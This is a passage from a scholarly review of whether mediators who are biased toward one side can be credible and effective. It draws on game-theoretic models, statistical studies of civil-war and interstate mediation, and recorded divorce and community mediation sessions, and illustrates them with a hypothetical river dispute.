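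The holder can therefore believe a mediator whose weight is between about 0.78 and 1.38, which includes one with exactly the holder's own preferences. A mild sympathiser with a weight of 0.5 would still lie to keep the peace, so the holder cannot believe her.

Both limits rise in proportion to how much the mediator minds conflict. If she lost 0.6 from a conflict instead of 0.3, her weight would have to be between about 1.57 and 2.77. Someone who agreed completely with the holder about the issue but hated war twice as much would no longer be believable. This is a problem for mediators, many of whom took up the work because they hate war.

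### Honest advice can increase the risk of war

An honest mediator does not always make conflict less likely. In the example, she gets each of the two hints half the time. The risk of conflict is 20% after one and 5% after the other, so it averages 12.5%, the same as without her. The holder still gains slightly from knowing more.

In the 2002 draft, Kydd works out what happens when the challenger's highest possible cost is not 0.4. If it is 0.7, the holder starts out confident and would offer nothing without a mediator. An honest mediator reduces the risk of conflict from about 29% to 21%. But if it is 0.3, the holder starts out so worried that it would concede enough to avoid any conflict. An honest mediator sometimes persuades it to concede less, which raises the risk from zero to about 3%.

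Kydd thinks mediators are more likely to get involved in the first kind of dispute, because a party that is already making large concessions does not need a mediator. This seems reasonable, though his published article says simply that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict. By his own figures, whether it does depends on how confident the holder is before the mediator arrives.

### Why the other side would agree

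A challenger may have to accept a mediator who favours its opponent. If the challenger is ready to fight, it should welcome such a mediator, because the opponent's friend is best able to convince the opponent that the challenger will fight. Kydd says NATO wanted a Russian mediator for this reason.

A bluffing challenger has more to fear from mediation because the mediator might expose it. But if only bluffers refused mediation, refusing would expose them too. In the 2002 draft, Kydd shows that every kind of challenger will accept the mediator if the holder would treat a refusal as a sign of weakness. If the holder would treat it as a sign of eagerness to fight, challengers would gain by refusing and none would accept. The model doesn't determine which interpretation is correct, but Kydd suggests that a social norm might.

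Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. The party with something to hide rejects the opposing side's preferred mediator when the two sides' interests are so far apart that the mediator cannot offer it an acceptable outcome, not because of the mediator's bias. Salamanca sees this as support for Touval and Zartman's view that parties accept biased mediators who can provide something they want.

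### The limits Kydd admits

Kydd models only one of the things mediators do, telling one side how willing the other is to fight. He acknowledges that real mediators also make proposals, control the agenda, flatter people and, if they represent powerful states, offer rewards or make threats. He defends his choice by arguing that most mediators at some point warn a party that the talks will fail without a concession.

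Kydd also concedes that his mediator may look more like an adviser, since she speaks to the holder once, before it makes its offer, and never proposes anything to the two sides together. He replies that mediators often act as advisers in this sense. This description fits the lender in the river dispute, who might privately tell the upstream government that its neighbour is serious about sabotaging the dam, but it fits someone chairing a meeting with both delegations in the room less well.

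Another exception concerns disputes over more than one issue. Kydd notes that a mediator could side with one party on one issue and with the other party on another. For example, she might support both the upstream state's plan to fill the reservoir in three years and the downstream state's demand for guaranteed water in a drought. By Kydd's logic, the upstream state could believe her when she said the downstream state would not accept three years, and the downstream state could believe her about the drought rules. He leaves this case for others to work out. It may be common, because international disputes often involve several issues.

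Finally, the model suggests that useful mediators are rare, because they must favour one side and also know something about the other that the favoured side does not. Haig's long association with British officials gave him a good sense of British resolve, but it was also part of the reason Argentina disregarded his opinion.

### What counts as unbiased

Much of the disagreement with Kydd comes from different definitions of bias. His unbiased mediator does not care how the parties settle the issue, which makes her neutral in the usual sense. A mediator who strongly wanted a compromise would not count as unbiased under his definition, even if she favoured neither side.

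Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, built a similar model from an early draft of Kydd's and concluded that impartial mediators will generally outperform biased ones. In his version, the opponent has either high or low resolve, so only two settlements are worth proposing. He calls a mediator impartial if her preferred outcome lies between the two. He considered requiring it to be exactly halfway, but rejected this because a mediator who was off by a hundredth would then count as biased.

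Suppose the two settlements on offer in the river dispute are three years and seven. A mediator who thinks five years is about right would count as impartial under Rauchhaus's definition. But she has a view on the substance, so she is not the indifferent mediator whom Kydd found useless. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, points out that the two results therefore do not necessarily conflict. He adds that Rauchhaus also found that a mediator who cares only about avoiding war is ineffective.

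In 2003, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam asked whether warring parties would believe what a mediator told them about their military power. They adapted a model in which each battle moves a war closer to one side's victory or the other's. According to Kydd, they found that the parties would believe neither a mediator who favoured one side nor one who wanted only peace.

The first half of that result seems to contradict Kydd, but Smith and Stam's biased mediator differs from his. She wants her side to get its way and does not care how much damage the war does. In Kydd's model, she would be too reckless to trust, because she would have no reason to tell her own side to back down. Smith and Stam did not test a mediator who favoured one side and also wanted to avoid war, so their model does not show whether Chernomyrdin could have been credible.

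In all three models, parties have no reason to believe a mediator who wants peace on any terms. This is a problem for the traditional case for neutrality, at least when the mediator's job includes saying who will fight. But a strong preference for a compromise may be enough to make her credible, even if she doesn't share either side's position.

### Building trust between the sides

Kydd later changed his argument by looking at a different cause of conflict. In his 2003 model, the holder does not know whether its opponent will fight. In his 2005 working paper, published in revised form in 2006, each side fears that the other will break its promises.

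A government and a rebel army deciding whether to send their fighters back to barracks may each be willing to keep an agreement if it thinks the other will. But some governments and some rebels would rather cheat. A mediator who has seen how both sides behaved in the past can tell each whether the other is trustworthy.

A mediator who favours the government does not want it to be cheated, so the government can believe what she says about the rebels. The rebels cannot believe what she says about the government, because she would like them to disarm even if the government planned to attack. In both of Kydd's models, a biased mediator can be credible to the side she favours, which is enough when only one side has to make a concession but not when both have to take a risk.

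A mediator who cares only about getting an agreement also fails here, because she would vouch for everyone, whatever she had seen. Kydd finds that both sides can believe a mediator only if she would rather have no deal than see either of them cheated. This "exploitation aversion", as he calls it, can come from wanting a moderate settlement, since cheating makes it more likely that one side will win outright. In Kydd's (2006) summary, the mediator must care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not be too averse to conflict.

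This is close to the concern for both sides that Simmel saw in the mother of two quarrelling brothers.

Kydd uses George Mitchell, who chaired the Northern Ireland peace talks in the 1990s, to show how unusual his conclusion is. Mitchell told the parties that his only interest was to help them and the people of Northern Ireland. Taken literally, this could mean that he wanted an end to the conflict on any terms, which in Kydd's model would have made him useless for building trust. But the talks produced the Good Friday Agreement in 1998. Perhaps the parties thought Mitchell would not have accepted a lopsided deal, or perhaps he succeeded for reasons that had little to do with vouching for anyone.

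A good reputation can partly replace exploitation aversion. If a mediator loses all future work when someone she has vouched for breaks a promise, she has a reason to be honest even if she is somewhat biased, though too much bias will still outweigh that reason. Kydd thinks this helps explain why Wehr and Lederach found that Central Americans trusted insiders who would stay after the talks. He contrasts these insiders with Clinton, who mediated between Israelis and Palestinians at Camp David in 2000. Success would have brought Clinton an enormous reward, and he could not expect to mediate anything comparable again.

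Reputation is probably a better check on a mediator's promises than on her warnings. If she vouches for the government and it then attacks, everyone can see that she was wrong. But if she warns that a challenger will fight and the other side gives way, nobody finds out whether the challenger was bluffing. Kydd made this point in his 2002 draft, before he developed the model of trust.

### Where the mediator's information comes from

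In all of these models, the mediator has information that the parties lack. Salamanca finds this implausible, arguing that Haig was not sure Britain would fight before he spoke to the British, and that it is more reasonable to think Margaret Thatcher's government convinced him. If so, Galtieri had another reason to ignore the warning, because even an honest messenger could have been repeating a British bluff.

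*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) examines a mediator who knows only what the parties tell her. Its simplest example resembles Kydd's, except that the challenger's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and the holder's is 0.1. Suppose the holder again has a 0.4 chance of winning. It can keep 0.5, which either kind of challenger would accept, or try to keep 0.9, which only the high-cost challenger would accept. Trying to keep 0.9 gives the holder 0.6 on average, so it takes a 50% risk of war.

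A mediator now asks the challenger about its costs and passes the answer to the holder. A high-cost challenger gets 0.1 if it tells the truth, and 0.5 if it claims low costs and the holder believes the mediator. It therefore lies to the mediator just as it would have lied to the holder, and the holder goes back to its gamble.

Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds more generally for private information about costs and resolve. If each side can fight instead of settling, a mediator cannot improve the outcome by carrying information between them, whatever her preferences and however often she does it. To improve it, she needs information from a source of her own. They give the example of Robert Gates, an American official who visited India and Pakistan during a crisis in 1990. He shared evidence from US intelligence and war games that a war would benefit neither country.

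If the mediator has an independent source of information, the example does allow for a truthful mediator who favours neither side. She must be indifferent between the possible settlements and also between war and peace. She would then have no reason to lie, but it is hard to imagine why she would become a mediator.

Salamanca is more optimistic about mediators who learn from the parties. In his model, one party has private information that matters to both, and the mediator commits in advance to a rule for blurring what she passes on. The party can then be more honest, because its opponent will never see exactly what it said. For most values in the model, the mediator's bias makes no difference. Where it matters, the mediator who succeeds favours the side that lacks the information, as Kydd's mediator does.

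This solution requires the mediator to follow her rule even when breaking it would help. Kydd had objected to earlier models of this kind because the mediator must sometimes allow a conflict she has learned enough to prevent. A person trying to stop a war probably would not do that, though a computer programmed with the rule would. Salamanca's result therefore depends on the parties believing that the mediator will keep to a procedure, while Kydd's depends on what they think she wants.

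### Facilitators who carry no messages about resolve

Kydd's 2003 argument does not apply to a facilitator who only runs the discussion. In a dispute over a dam, for example, she offers the upstream state no opinion on how far its neighbour would go to stop it. The parties do not have to decide whether to believe her on such questions, so she does not need to favour either of them.

She could easily end up in the role of Kydd's mediator, though. During a coffee break, an upstream delegate might ask her whether the other side is really prepared to walk out. If she says yes, the delegate should wonder whether she is saying so to keep the talks going. If she knows only what the downstream delegates have told her, Fey and Ramsay's result suggests that her answer is of little use anyway. She would do better to suggest that the delegate ask the other side directly.

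Touval and Zartman's argument for biased mediators depends on the mediator having leverage over the side they favour. Most facilitators have no leverage, so the argument does little to justify bias in facilitation. If a facilitator in a river dispute favours the upstream state, for example, the downstream state gets a biased facilitator without gaining any influence over its opponent.

Kydd's later work on trust is more relevant, because facilitators often vouch for people, sometimes without noticing. A convener who invites someone to a private meeting implicitly tells the others that this person is serious and will respect the rules. If she favours one side, the other may suspect that she vouches too readily for her friends. If her funding depends on producing a joint statement, both sides may suspect that she would vouch for anyone. A facilitator who has occasionally cancelled a meeting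 because a delegation was acting in bad faith should be easier to believe.

Both sides may also be unsure of facts that neither has a reason to hide, such as how quickly the riverbed will silt up or how a dry decade would affect the two countries. In his 2002 draft, Kydd suggests that an unbiased expert could be useful in such cases, because the uncertainty is about the world, not about whether someone is bluffing. A facilitator could commission a study of the river without favouring anyone, as long as neither delegation thought she had chosen the experts to get a particular answer.

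In unofficial talks, the participants are usually the ones who carry messages about resolve. An upstream engineer who comes home and warns her ministry that the downstream state is serious is in much the same position as Chernomyrdin in Belgrade. Her ministry knows that she wants the dam and would not recommend a concession lightly. She has also spent several days with the other side, so she may have learned something the ministry does not know. If Kydd is right, a meeting can use biased messengers even when the facilitator is not one of them, provided the convener invites delegates whose governments still trust them.

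## Whether ties to one side help or hurt agreement

Since the mid-2000s, political scientists have used records of real mediations to test whether biased mediators do better than unbiased ones. Most of these studies found that a tie to one side helps, at least in getting an agreement signed. But parties choose their mediators, and mediators choose which conflicts to take on, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the ties.

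### Ties to governments and rebels

In a 2007 study of civil wars, Isak Svensson used data on mediation from 1989 to 2003. He counted a mediator as biased if it had previously supported the government or the rebels. In *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), Svensson reports that mediators tied to the government were particularly effective in bringing about negotiated settlements. Mediators tied to the rebels had no effect on whether the sides reached an agreement.

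In Svensson's explanation, a government that recognises a rebel army and lets it run a province cannot easily take either concession back, so it fears that the rebels will exploit their new position. The rebels can reduce this fear by accepting a mediator who is friendly to the government, because that mediator has a reason to protect the government if the rebels cheat.

A biased mediator can also get the side it favors to make concessions. Lee describes how Henry Kissinger's talks between Egypt and Israel broke down in March 1975. President Ford told Israel's leaders that the United States would reassess its policy in the region, and Washington then refused to sign new arms deals with Israel until September, when Israel and Egypt signed an interim agreement on the Sinai.

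Ties may also affect what an agreement contains. In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Svensson (2009) examined 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. He argued that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and so tend to hurry, while biased ones want terms that protect their side. Agreements reached with biased mediators were more likely to include power sharing, provisions on justice and third-party security guarantees.

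The terms also depended on which side the mediator had supported. Mediators tied to the rebels were associated with political power sharing and outside security guarantees. Those tied to the government were associated with territorial power sharing, such as self-rule for a region, and with amnesties for the government's side. Svensson acknowledges that these amnesties may let people who violated human rights go free. Some might be amnesties that the United Nations tells its mediators not to endorse.

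With a sample of 124 agreements, chance alone could produce a considerable difference in how often agreements with and without biased mediators included power sharing. If half of the agreements had biased mediators, and about half of each group included power sharing, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points either way. It would be wider if several agreements came from the same war, since those would not be independent.

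In his dissertation, *Elusive Peacemakers*, Svensson found no association between neutral mediators and success. But in 2013 he wrote that neutral mediators too are associated with negotiated settlements, though perhaps with weaker terms.

### Disputes between states

In a 2008 article on disputes between states, Burcu Savun tested Kydd's prediction that biased mediators can be more believable. She included only mediations by states that mainly passed information between the parties, the activity Kydd modelled. As Lee explains, Savun scored each mediator's relationship with each disputant on past conflict, trade and alliances, then measured the difference between the two. Biased mediators were more effective, even after she accounted for the kind of information the mediator could provide, whether the mediator was a major power, the number of deaths and each disputant's type of government.

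Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2011 study of claims over land, sea and rivers in the Western Hemisphere. The more a mediator's trade and alliances favoured one side, the more likely it was to get involved and to succeed. They also describe ways an unbiased mediator could be credible. For example, a democratic government has a reason not to deceive the parties, because journalists at home may find out.

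Lee points out that this second study does not separate mediators who only carried messages from those who made threats or offered rewards. Its result could therefore reflect the leverage Touval and Zartman described, and it gives only limited support to Kydd's argument about information.

Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon (2011) also studied territorial, maritime and river claims, but they compared mediation with arbitration and adjudication, in which a third party issues a binding decision. They found that states are reluctant to give this power to a biased third party. Biased third parties were less effective overall because they rarely got to use the methods that work best. This suggests that a tie can keep a third party from being given a more useful role, which is consistent with the finding that biased mediators do well at mediation.

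Other statistical studies give less support to biased mediation. The data analysis in Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* supported his model's conclusion in favour of impartial mediators. Lee analysed 294 mediations by states in interstate disputes between 1945 and 1999 and found that neither the mediator's impartiality nor its interest in the dispute explained success on its own, but the sum of the two did. A less impartial mediator could make up for it by having more at stake, perhaps because the parties then expected it to commit more resources.

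### Teams with ties to both sides

Many conflicts have several mediators, which makes it harder to classify a mediation as biased or neutral. Svensson counted a group of mediators as biased if any member had a tie to one side, so his biased category includes groups that also had neutral members. He suggests that such mixed groups might be particularly effective. Some of the success he attributes to bias could therefore come from combining biased and neutral mediators.

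In the newest statistical study, *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga (2024) examined attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved more than one mediator. She called an effort balanced if it included mediators biased towards each side. Balanced efforts were more likely to produce an agreement, but only when the team was small. Larger teams have problems that balance may not solve, such as mediators leaving the work to each other.

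Menninga's finding is some of the best evidence for the idea behind the mixed teams that Kelman and Saunders used, although Menninga studied official negotiations and other mediation efforts, not unofficial workshops. It also fits Kydd's later work on trust, since each side has an ally who would object if that side were cheated.

*Leanings and Dealings*, a study of all civil war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, found something similar within single organisations. Organisations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict, though both kinds might look equally balanced.

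A neutral mediator can also help by bringing in a biased one. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization. According to Svensson, this helped turn the United States from a supporter of one side into a peace broker. He adds that many people now consider Sweden's work a more lasting achievement than Norway's direct mediation in the Oslo talks.

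### Selection effects

None of these success rates is a reliable measure of a mediator's effectiveness on its own, because mediators are not assigned to conflicts at random. A symposium report from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) compares this to judging hospitals by how many of their patients die. More people die in a hospital than in a student health centre because the hospital gets sicker patients.

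Suppose there are 100 easy conflicts and 100 hard ones. Any mediator, biased or neutral, has a 60% chance of getting an agreement in an easy conflict and a 20% chance in a hard one. The parties accept biased mediators mostly in the easy conflicts, so neutral mediators get most of the hard ones.

| Mediator | Easy conflicts settled | Hard conflicts settled | All conflicts settled |
|---|---|---|---|
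| Biased | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 of 100 |
| Neutral | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28 of 100 |

Biased mediators appear to be 24 percentage points more successful, even though bias makes no difference. Even if bias lowered the chance of agreement by 10 percentage points in every conflict, biased mediators would still look more successful. They would settle 40 easy conflicts and 2 hard ones, for an overall success rate of 42%, compared with 28% for neutral mediators.

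Researchers can measure deaths, the length of a war and the balance of forces, but not whether a president has privately decided to settle. If presidents who have made that decision tend to ask an ally to mediate, the ally will get credit for an agreement that was already likely. Comparing biased and neutral mediators separately in easy and hard conflicts would remove this false advantage for biased mediators, but researchers would need to know which conflicts were easy to settle.

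Svensson argues in *Luxury of Choice* that parties who expect to make large concessions look for biased mediators to protect their interests, and he found support for this in his data on peace agreements. This would make biased mediators look better at producing detailed agreements, even if the parties would have agreed to much the same terms without them.

Savun and Lee both used statistical models meant to reduce this problem. Lee's model has one part that estimates whether mediation takes place and another that estimates whether it succeeds. Linking the two parts allows for unmeasured causes that affect both outcomes. This is better than comparing raw success rates, but it depends on assumptions about those causes that nobody can fully check.

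Selection also differs by type of conflict. Svensson found that parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most damaging conflicts, which is not true of disputes between states. Governments try to avoid mediation because it can give rebels international recognition, which is one reason rebels want it. A mediator's low success rate in civil wars is therefore not good evidence that it would do badly in a dispute between states.

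Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that there is a selection effect among mediators, in which the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. This depends on his claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and presumably on their having more reason to get involved than an unbiased third party with nothing to gain. If he is right, too many mediators are biased, and their frequent involvement is little evidence of how useful they are. His evidence for their ineffectiveness is qualitative, so it does not directly overturn the statistical results of Svensson and Savun.

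Another difficulty is that the data mostly include biased mediators whom both sides accepted. In *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, the parties accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great, and such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one. A study of accepted mediators could therefore find that bias does no harm, even though the parties would have rejected a more biased mediator.

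A PRIO (2025) report on mediation in civil wars with regional involvement describes this kind of failure. Some outside powers presented themselves as mediators while fighting in the conflict. They lacked credibility and put their own interests first, and other parties in the country rejected them. The report is not a statistical study, but its examples suggest that findings about a government with a history of supporting one side may not extend to a government whose soldiers are still fighting for it.

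### What happens after the signing

The studies also disagree partly because they measure different kinds of success. Svensson's 2007 study examined whether the sides reached an agreement, and his 2009 study examined the agreement's terms. He rates agreements with power sharing and security guarantees as higher quality because earlier research had linked such provisions to lasting peace, though an agreement that contains them all can still collapse.

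Angola's 1994 Lusaka Protocol would count as a success in a study of signed agreements but as a failure in a study of whether peace lasted five years. The United States, Russia and Portugal worked with the United Nations to broker it between the government and the UNITA rebels, and the war resumed four years later.

Menninga's earlier dissertation, *Multiparty Mediation*, tested separately whether the parties reached an agreement, whether they got through the difficult first two months after it, and whether peace lasted. In her 2024 article, balance also affected whether an agreement stopped the violence, but not in the way she had expected. The finding that balanced teams help with agreements therefore does not show that they end wars.

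What a mediator does may also affect each kind of success differently. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) examines international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation, in which a mediator uses rewards or threats, had the strongest effect on whether the sides signed a formal agreement. Facilitation, in which the mediator helps them communicate, did most to reduce tension after the crisis.

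An article in E-IR uses this result to question the case for biased mediators. It argues that such mediators tend to manipulate, and that counting agreements over a short period can make them look better than they are. This is plausible, since a party that signs to keep its weapons supply may stop cooperating once the pressure ends. But ties to one side do not determine a mediator's style. A mediator with a close ally in the talks can still only carry messages, so the crisis study does not directly show that ties produce weaker agreements.

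### What researchers count as bias

All of these findings concern ties that researchers can measure from outside the talks. The table shows what the main studies used.

| Study | Conflicts | Measure of bias | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svensson (2007) | Civil wars, 1989–2003 | Past support for one side | Agreement |
| Svensson (2009) | 124 peace agreements in civil wars, 1989–2004 | Past support for one side | Terms |
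| Savun (2008) | Disputes between states, with mediators who mainly passed information | Past conflict, trade and alliances | Success of mediation |
| Crescenzi and colleagues (2011) | Territorial, maritime and river claims in the Western Hemisphere | Trade and alliances | Success of mediation |
| *Leanings and Dealings* | Civil war mediation by international organisations, 1975–2004 | Member states' support for the sides | Success of mediation |
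| Menninga (2024) | Civil war mediation, 1989–2005 | Biases combined across the team | Agreement and end of violence |

Trade figures and alliances do not measure what a mediator thinks about the substance of a dispute. By these measures, the foreign government lending money for the dam in the river dispute would count as biased, but the hydrologist with her published opinion and the judge who favours the upstream delegation's leader would not. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a facilitator needs to be neutral or impartial.

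Biased mediators succeed fairly often, which counts against one argument for neutrality, that parties can never work with a mediator who has an obvious tie to their opponent. But many of those mediators were states with leverage that most facilitators and conveners lack.

Measuring the difference between a mediator's ties to each side also hides how strong those ties are. A country that is allied with both disputants and trades equally with them scores near zero, as does a distant country that has never dealt with either. Simmel's mother and his judge from another city would score the same. *Leanings and Dealings* suggests that the distinction matters, since organisations with support for both sides did better than disinterested ones.

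The parties may also see bias that a dataset does not record. Norway was mediating in Sri Lanka when the government and the Tamil Tiger rebels agreed to a truce in 2002. Norway helped the Tigers build up the organisation they needed to take part in a peace process, and the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as partial to the Tigers. Svensson presents this as a risk of helping the weaker side in an unequal conflict. A measure based on support before the talks would miss this change in perception, which may have affected the talks more than any earlier tie.

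Finally, a mediator with ties to one side often knows that side well. A government that has dealt with a rebel army for twenty years will probably know which commander can make decisions and which threats are serious. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that diplomats who know the country and the combatants well, and have connections with civil society, are more effective mediators. If so, some of the apparent benefit of a tie may come from what the mediator has learned, and a well-informed mediator without the tie might do just as well.

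### What data would settle the question

Better data would record, for each conflict, who offered to mediate, whom each side rejected and why. This would show whether ties help a mediator once talks begin, or whether the parties screen out mediators whose ties would have caused trouble. Many offers are confidential, so researchers would probably need foreign ministry archives or interviews with both sides.

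Researchers would also need to record a mediator's ties, stake, opinions and conduct separately. Evidence of the mediator's opinions would have to date from before the talks, since a researcher who knows that a mediation failed may be quicker to describe the mediator as prejudiced. Transcripts or notes could show how the mediator behaved. Researchers would then need to record several outcomes for each case, such as whether the sides signed, what they signed and whether they were still keeping to it five years later.

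Even very detailed records would leave some doubt about selection. Studying organisations whose member states take turns leading peace efforts could reduce that doubt. If a country takes over because its turn has come, and not because a party asked for it, its ties to the parties are closer to random. However, there may be too few such cases for a precise estimate, and the parties could still refuse to work with the new chair.

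Random assignment would be the most convincing way to test whether a mediator's ties matter. No government at war will let a researcher choose its mediator at random, but the method is more feasible in small unofficial dialogues. In Ethiopia, Svensson and Karen Brounéus randomly selected participants for a dialogue from people who had said they were interested. This tests the dialogue's effect on participants, not whether the facilitator's ties matter. A similar project could randomly assign groups to a facilitator from one community, a facilitator from the other, a mixed pair or an outsider. The participants would have much less to lose than a government or a rebel army, but their situation would be fairly close to that of people in a Track Two meeting.

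## Whether a facilitator's views distort the process

Datasets on peace processes record a mediator's alliances but not how the mediator runs meetings. To find out whether a facilitator's opinions affect the discussion, researchers have to listen to it, and governments seldom let outsiders record their talks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the mediation of divorces, small claims and disputes between neighbours, along with a few laboratory experiments.

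### What a divorce mediator chose to follow up

Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989), in *Selective Facilitation*, studied recordings of 45 mediation sessions at an independent British service, in which three mediators handled 15 cases. They wanted recordings because people tend to make themselves look competent when they describe a meeting afterwards, and mediators also have a service to promote.

Their article analyses about thirteen minutes of one session. Paul and Hazel, a couple with two small children, had agreed on custody, visits and child support, but not on the family home. Paul was staying with his sister and wanted to sell the home so he could buy somewhere to live. Hazel wanted to stay in the family home with the children. She then mentioned that they also owned and rented out a second house, which Paul wanted to sell too.

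The mediator apparently had not known about the second house, and she almost immediately asked Paul whether he could live in it. He said it had tenants. She asked whether he could get them to leave, and he eventually conceded that he might. When she asked if he would like to live there, he said he wanted the house empty so that he could raise money from it. She then asked whether one house each would be an equal division, and Paul objected that the family home was worth much more. The mediator recalled that Hazel's father had paid off its mortgage, which might entitle Hazel to a larger share, but Hazel did not want to claim one on those grounds.

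The mediator never asked what the two houses might sell for or what each parent could buy with the money. When Paul said that he could not afford the child support while Hazel stayed in the house, the mediator replied that she didn't think he was proposing to take the children's home away, which was hard for him to contradict. She then checked that Hazel was willing to try the support plan, offered to send everyone a written summary, and said she would suggest another meeting only if one of them wanted it.

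Greatbatch and Dingwall call this "selective facilitation", in which the mediator gives the parties more chances to discuss the outcome she favours than the one she doesn't. They distinguish it from ordinary chairing, such as keeping people to the topic, which need not push towards any result. The bias was in the pattern of the mediator's questions, so if Paul had complained, she could have defended almost every remark as a summary of his position or a possibility worth considering.

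The hydrologist in the river dispute could do the same without breaking any rule about equal time. After hearing each delegation for twenty minutes, she might ask five questions about how the upstream state could manage to wait seven years for a full reservoir, and none about how the farmers could cope if it were filled in three. She would probably think of her questions as problem-solving.

Greatbatch and Dingwall do not accuse the mediator of acting unethically. She was supporting Hazel, and arguably the children, and they think most people would regard Hazel as the weaker party. Nor do Greatbatch and Dingwall claim that the couple would have reached a different result if the mediator had explored a sale. Paul did say at the end that he had sometimes felt a solicitor should be handling the matter, while Hazel would have liked more sessions.

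The mediator learned of the second house during the session, so she cannot have arrived with a plan for dividing the two, but she seems to have formed one within moments. A convener who excluded everyone with a published opinion would still have accepted her. Similarly, a facilitator who has never thought about reservoirs may prefer one schedule by midday on the first day.

It is less clear how often this happens. Greatbatch and Dingwall report that the mediators in their sample regularly pressed for some options and against others, but they give no count. They describe another session from the project in which a mediator dissuaded one party from offering terms that the other would have accepted, though they say such open obstruction was unusual. All the mediators at this service were experienced social workers, and mediators with different training might steer less, or towards different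 outcomes.

### The advantage of speaking first

A session can also favour one party even when the mediator has no preferred outcome. Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, drew on more than 30 taped sessions from community programmes in western Massachusetts and on interviews with 15 mediators. They treat neutrality as a matter of how a mediator manages the parties' stories, rather than as a personal quality. In 24 of 30 cases, the second party to speak simply denied what the first had said. Cobb and Rifkin infer that one party often fails to establish that it has a legitimate account of its own.

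Suppose the downstream delegation opens the river talks by saying that the upstream state is stealing water from poor farmers. The upstream delegation then spends its turn denying this. If the upstream delegation had spoken first and described hospitals without electricity, the downstream delegation would have had to show that it did not oppose power for hospitals. In either case, a facilitator who asks both sides to address "the main issue" has probably adopted the first speaker's definition of it. Giving the second delegation equal time does not help much if it spends all of that time defending itself.

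Cobb's *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* reports that the 30 sessions took place at five New England centres, that courts had referred 26 of the cases, and that 24 sessions ended in agreement. If the 24 sessions in which the second speaker only denied the first speaker's story were among these same 30, at least 18 of them ended in agreement. An agreement is therefore weak evidence that both sides got to present their own account.

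Speaking order may not have caused the high rate of denial. When a court refers a case, the person with the complaint may well speak first, and the person accused would probably deny it whoever spoke first. To test this, researchers would need to vary who opens in otherwise similar disputes and see whether the discussion and the terms of any agreement changed.

Cobb also argues that mediation has its own moral code, which treats all the parties' moral views as legitimate, avoids blame and turns claims about rights into statements about needs. Cobb found this in 80% of the sessions in which someone told a story of violence. A mediator who asks a woman what she needs from the man who hit her may not want to help him, but the question moves the conversation away from what he did. If a state comes to talks to accuse its neighbour of breaking a treaty, a facilitator who keeps asking about its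 interests could have the same effect. Rouhana and Korper made a similar criticism of workshops between unequal groups.

### Correcting an imbalance can look like bias

Cheevers (2020), in *Neutrality in Irish mediation, one concept, different meanings*, explains that Cobb and Rifkin found mediators using "neutrality" in two senses. One is impartiality, or guarding against their own biases and ideology. The other is equidistance, which can involve favouring first one party and then the other to keep them in balance. When the second speaker is stuck, a mediator who helps them tell a fuller story is restoring the balance, but the first speaker sees only that the mediator has started helping the opponent.

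*Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias* examines a mediation over a small claim in which a party accused the mediator of bias during the session. The session was one of thirty that researchers had videotaped, so they could use the tape to look for what had led to the complaint and what part the mediator had played in it.

Attempts to help the weaker side may also have little effect. Ippolito and Pruitt (1990), in *Power Balancing in Mediation*, found that mediators tried to correct differences in power by drawing out passive people, criticising aggressive ones and putting embarrassing questions to those who argued most. These efforts did not balance power, but the differences in power did not lead to unequal agreements.

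### How partisans judge the same third party

Even if a facilitator runs a meeting fairly, the parties may think it was unfair. Experiments can test this better than transcripts, because researchers can show people the same behaviour and change only what those people know about the facilitator.

Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker (1991), in *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation*, separated whose side a mediator was on from what the mediator recommended. Each participant was in a dispute handled by a mediator who gained either when the participant gained or when the participant lost. The paper calls this alignment, though it was a stake in the outcome. Either kind of mediator could then recommend terms that were favourable to the participant, even-handed or unfavourable.

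Wittmer and colleagues found that participants distrusted a favourable recommendation when it came from a mediator aligned against them. They call this the "Trojan horse effect", and it also made the mediator less acceptable. Their results suggest that participants reacted less negatively to an unfavourable recommendation when the mediator was on their side.

Arad and Carnevale (1994), in *Partisanship Effects in Judgments of Fairness and Trust in Third Parties*, used a real conflict. They asked people to evaluate proposals for Jerusalem, and varied three things:

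- The people judging the proposal were either pro-Israeli or neutral.
- The proposal was either pro-Israeli or even-handed.
- The label on the third party described it as pro-Israeli, pro-Palestinian, neutral or of unknown persuasion.

In an experiment on third-party proposals for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, neutral participants judged the third party's trustworthiness by whether its proposal was even-handed, while pro-Israeli participants judged it by whether the proposal was good for Israel. Neutral participants also trusted the third party labeled neutral, and pro-Israeli participants trusted the one labeled pro-Israeli, however fair the proposal was. Pro-Israeli participants trusted a pro-Israeli third party that made an even-handed proposal more than a pro-Palestinian one that made the same proposal.

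Arad and Carnevale conclude that conduct which impresses neutral observers is likely to look biased to the disputants. This can happen because each side judges the mediator's fairness from its own position. Suppose a mediator in the river dispute proposes filling the reservoir over five years. If the upstream delegation thinks three years is fair and the downstream delegation thinks seven is, each will think the proposal favours the other side by two years.

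A mediator can be biased even if both sides complain. A six-year proposal would also annoy both delegations, although it is much closer to what the downstream state wants. Mediators who take comfort from being unpopular with everyone should check how far their proposal is from each side's position.

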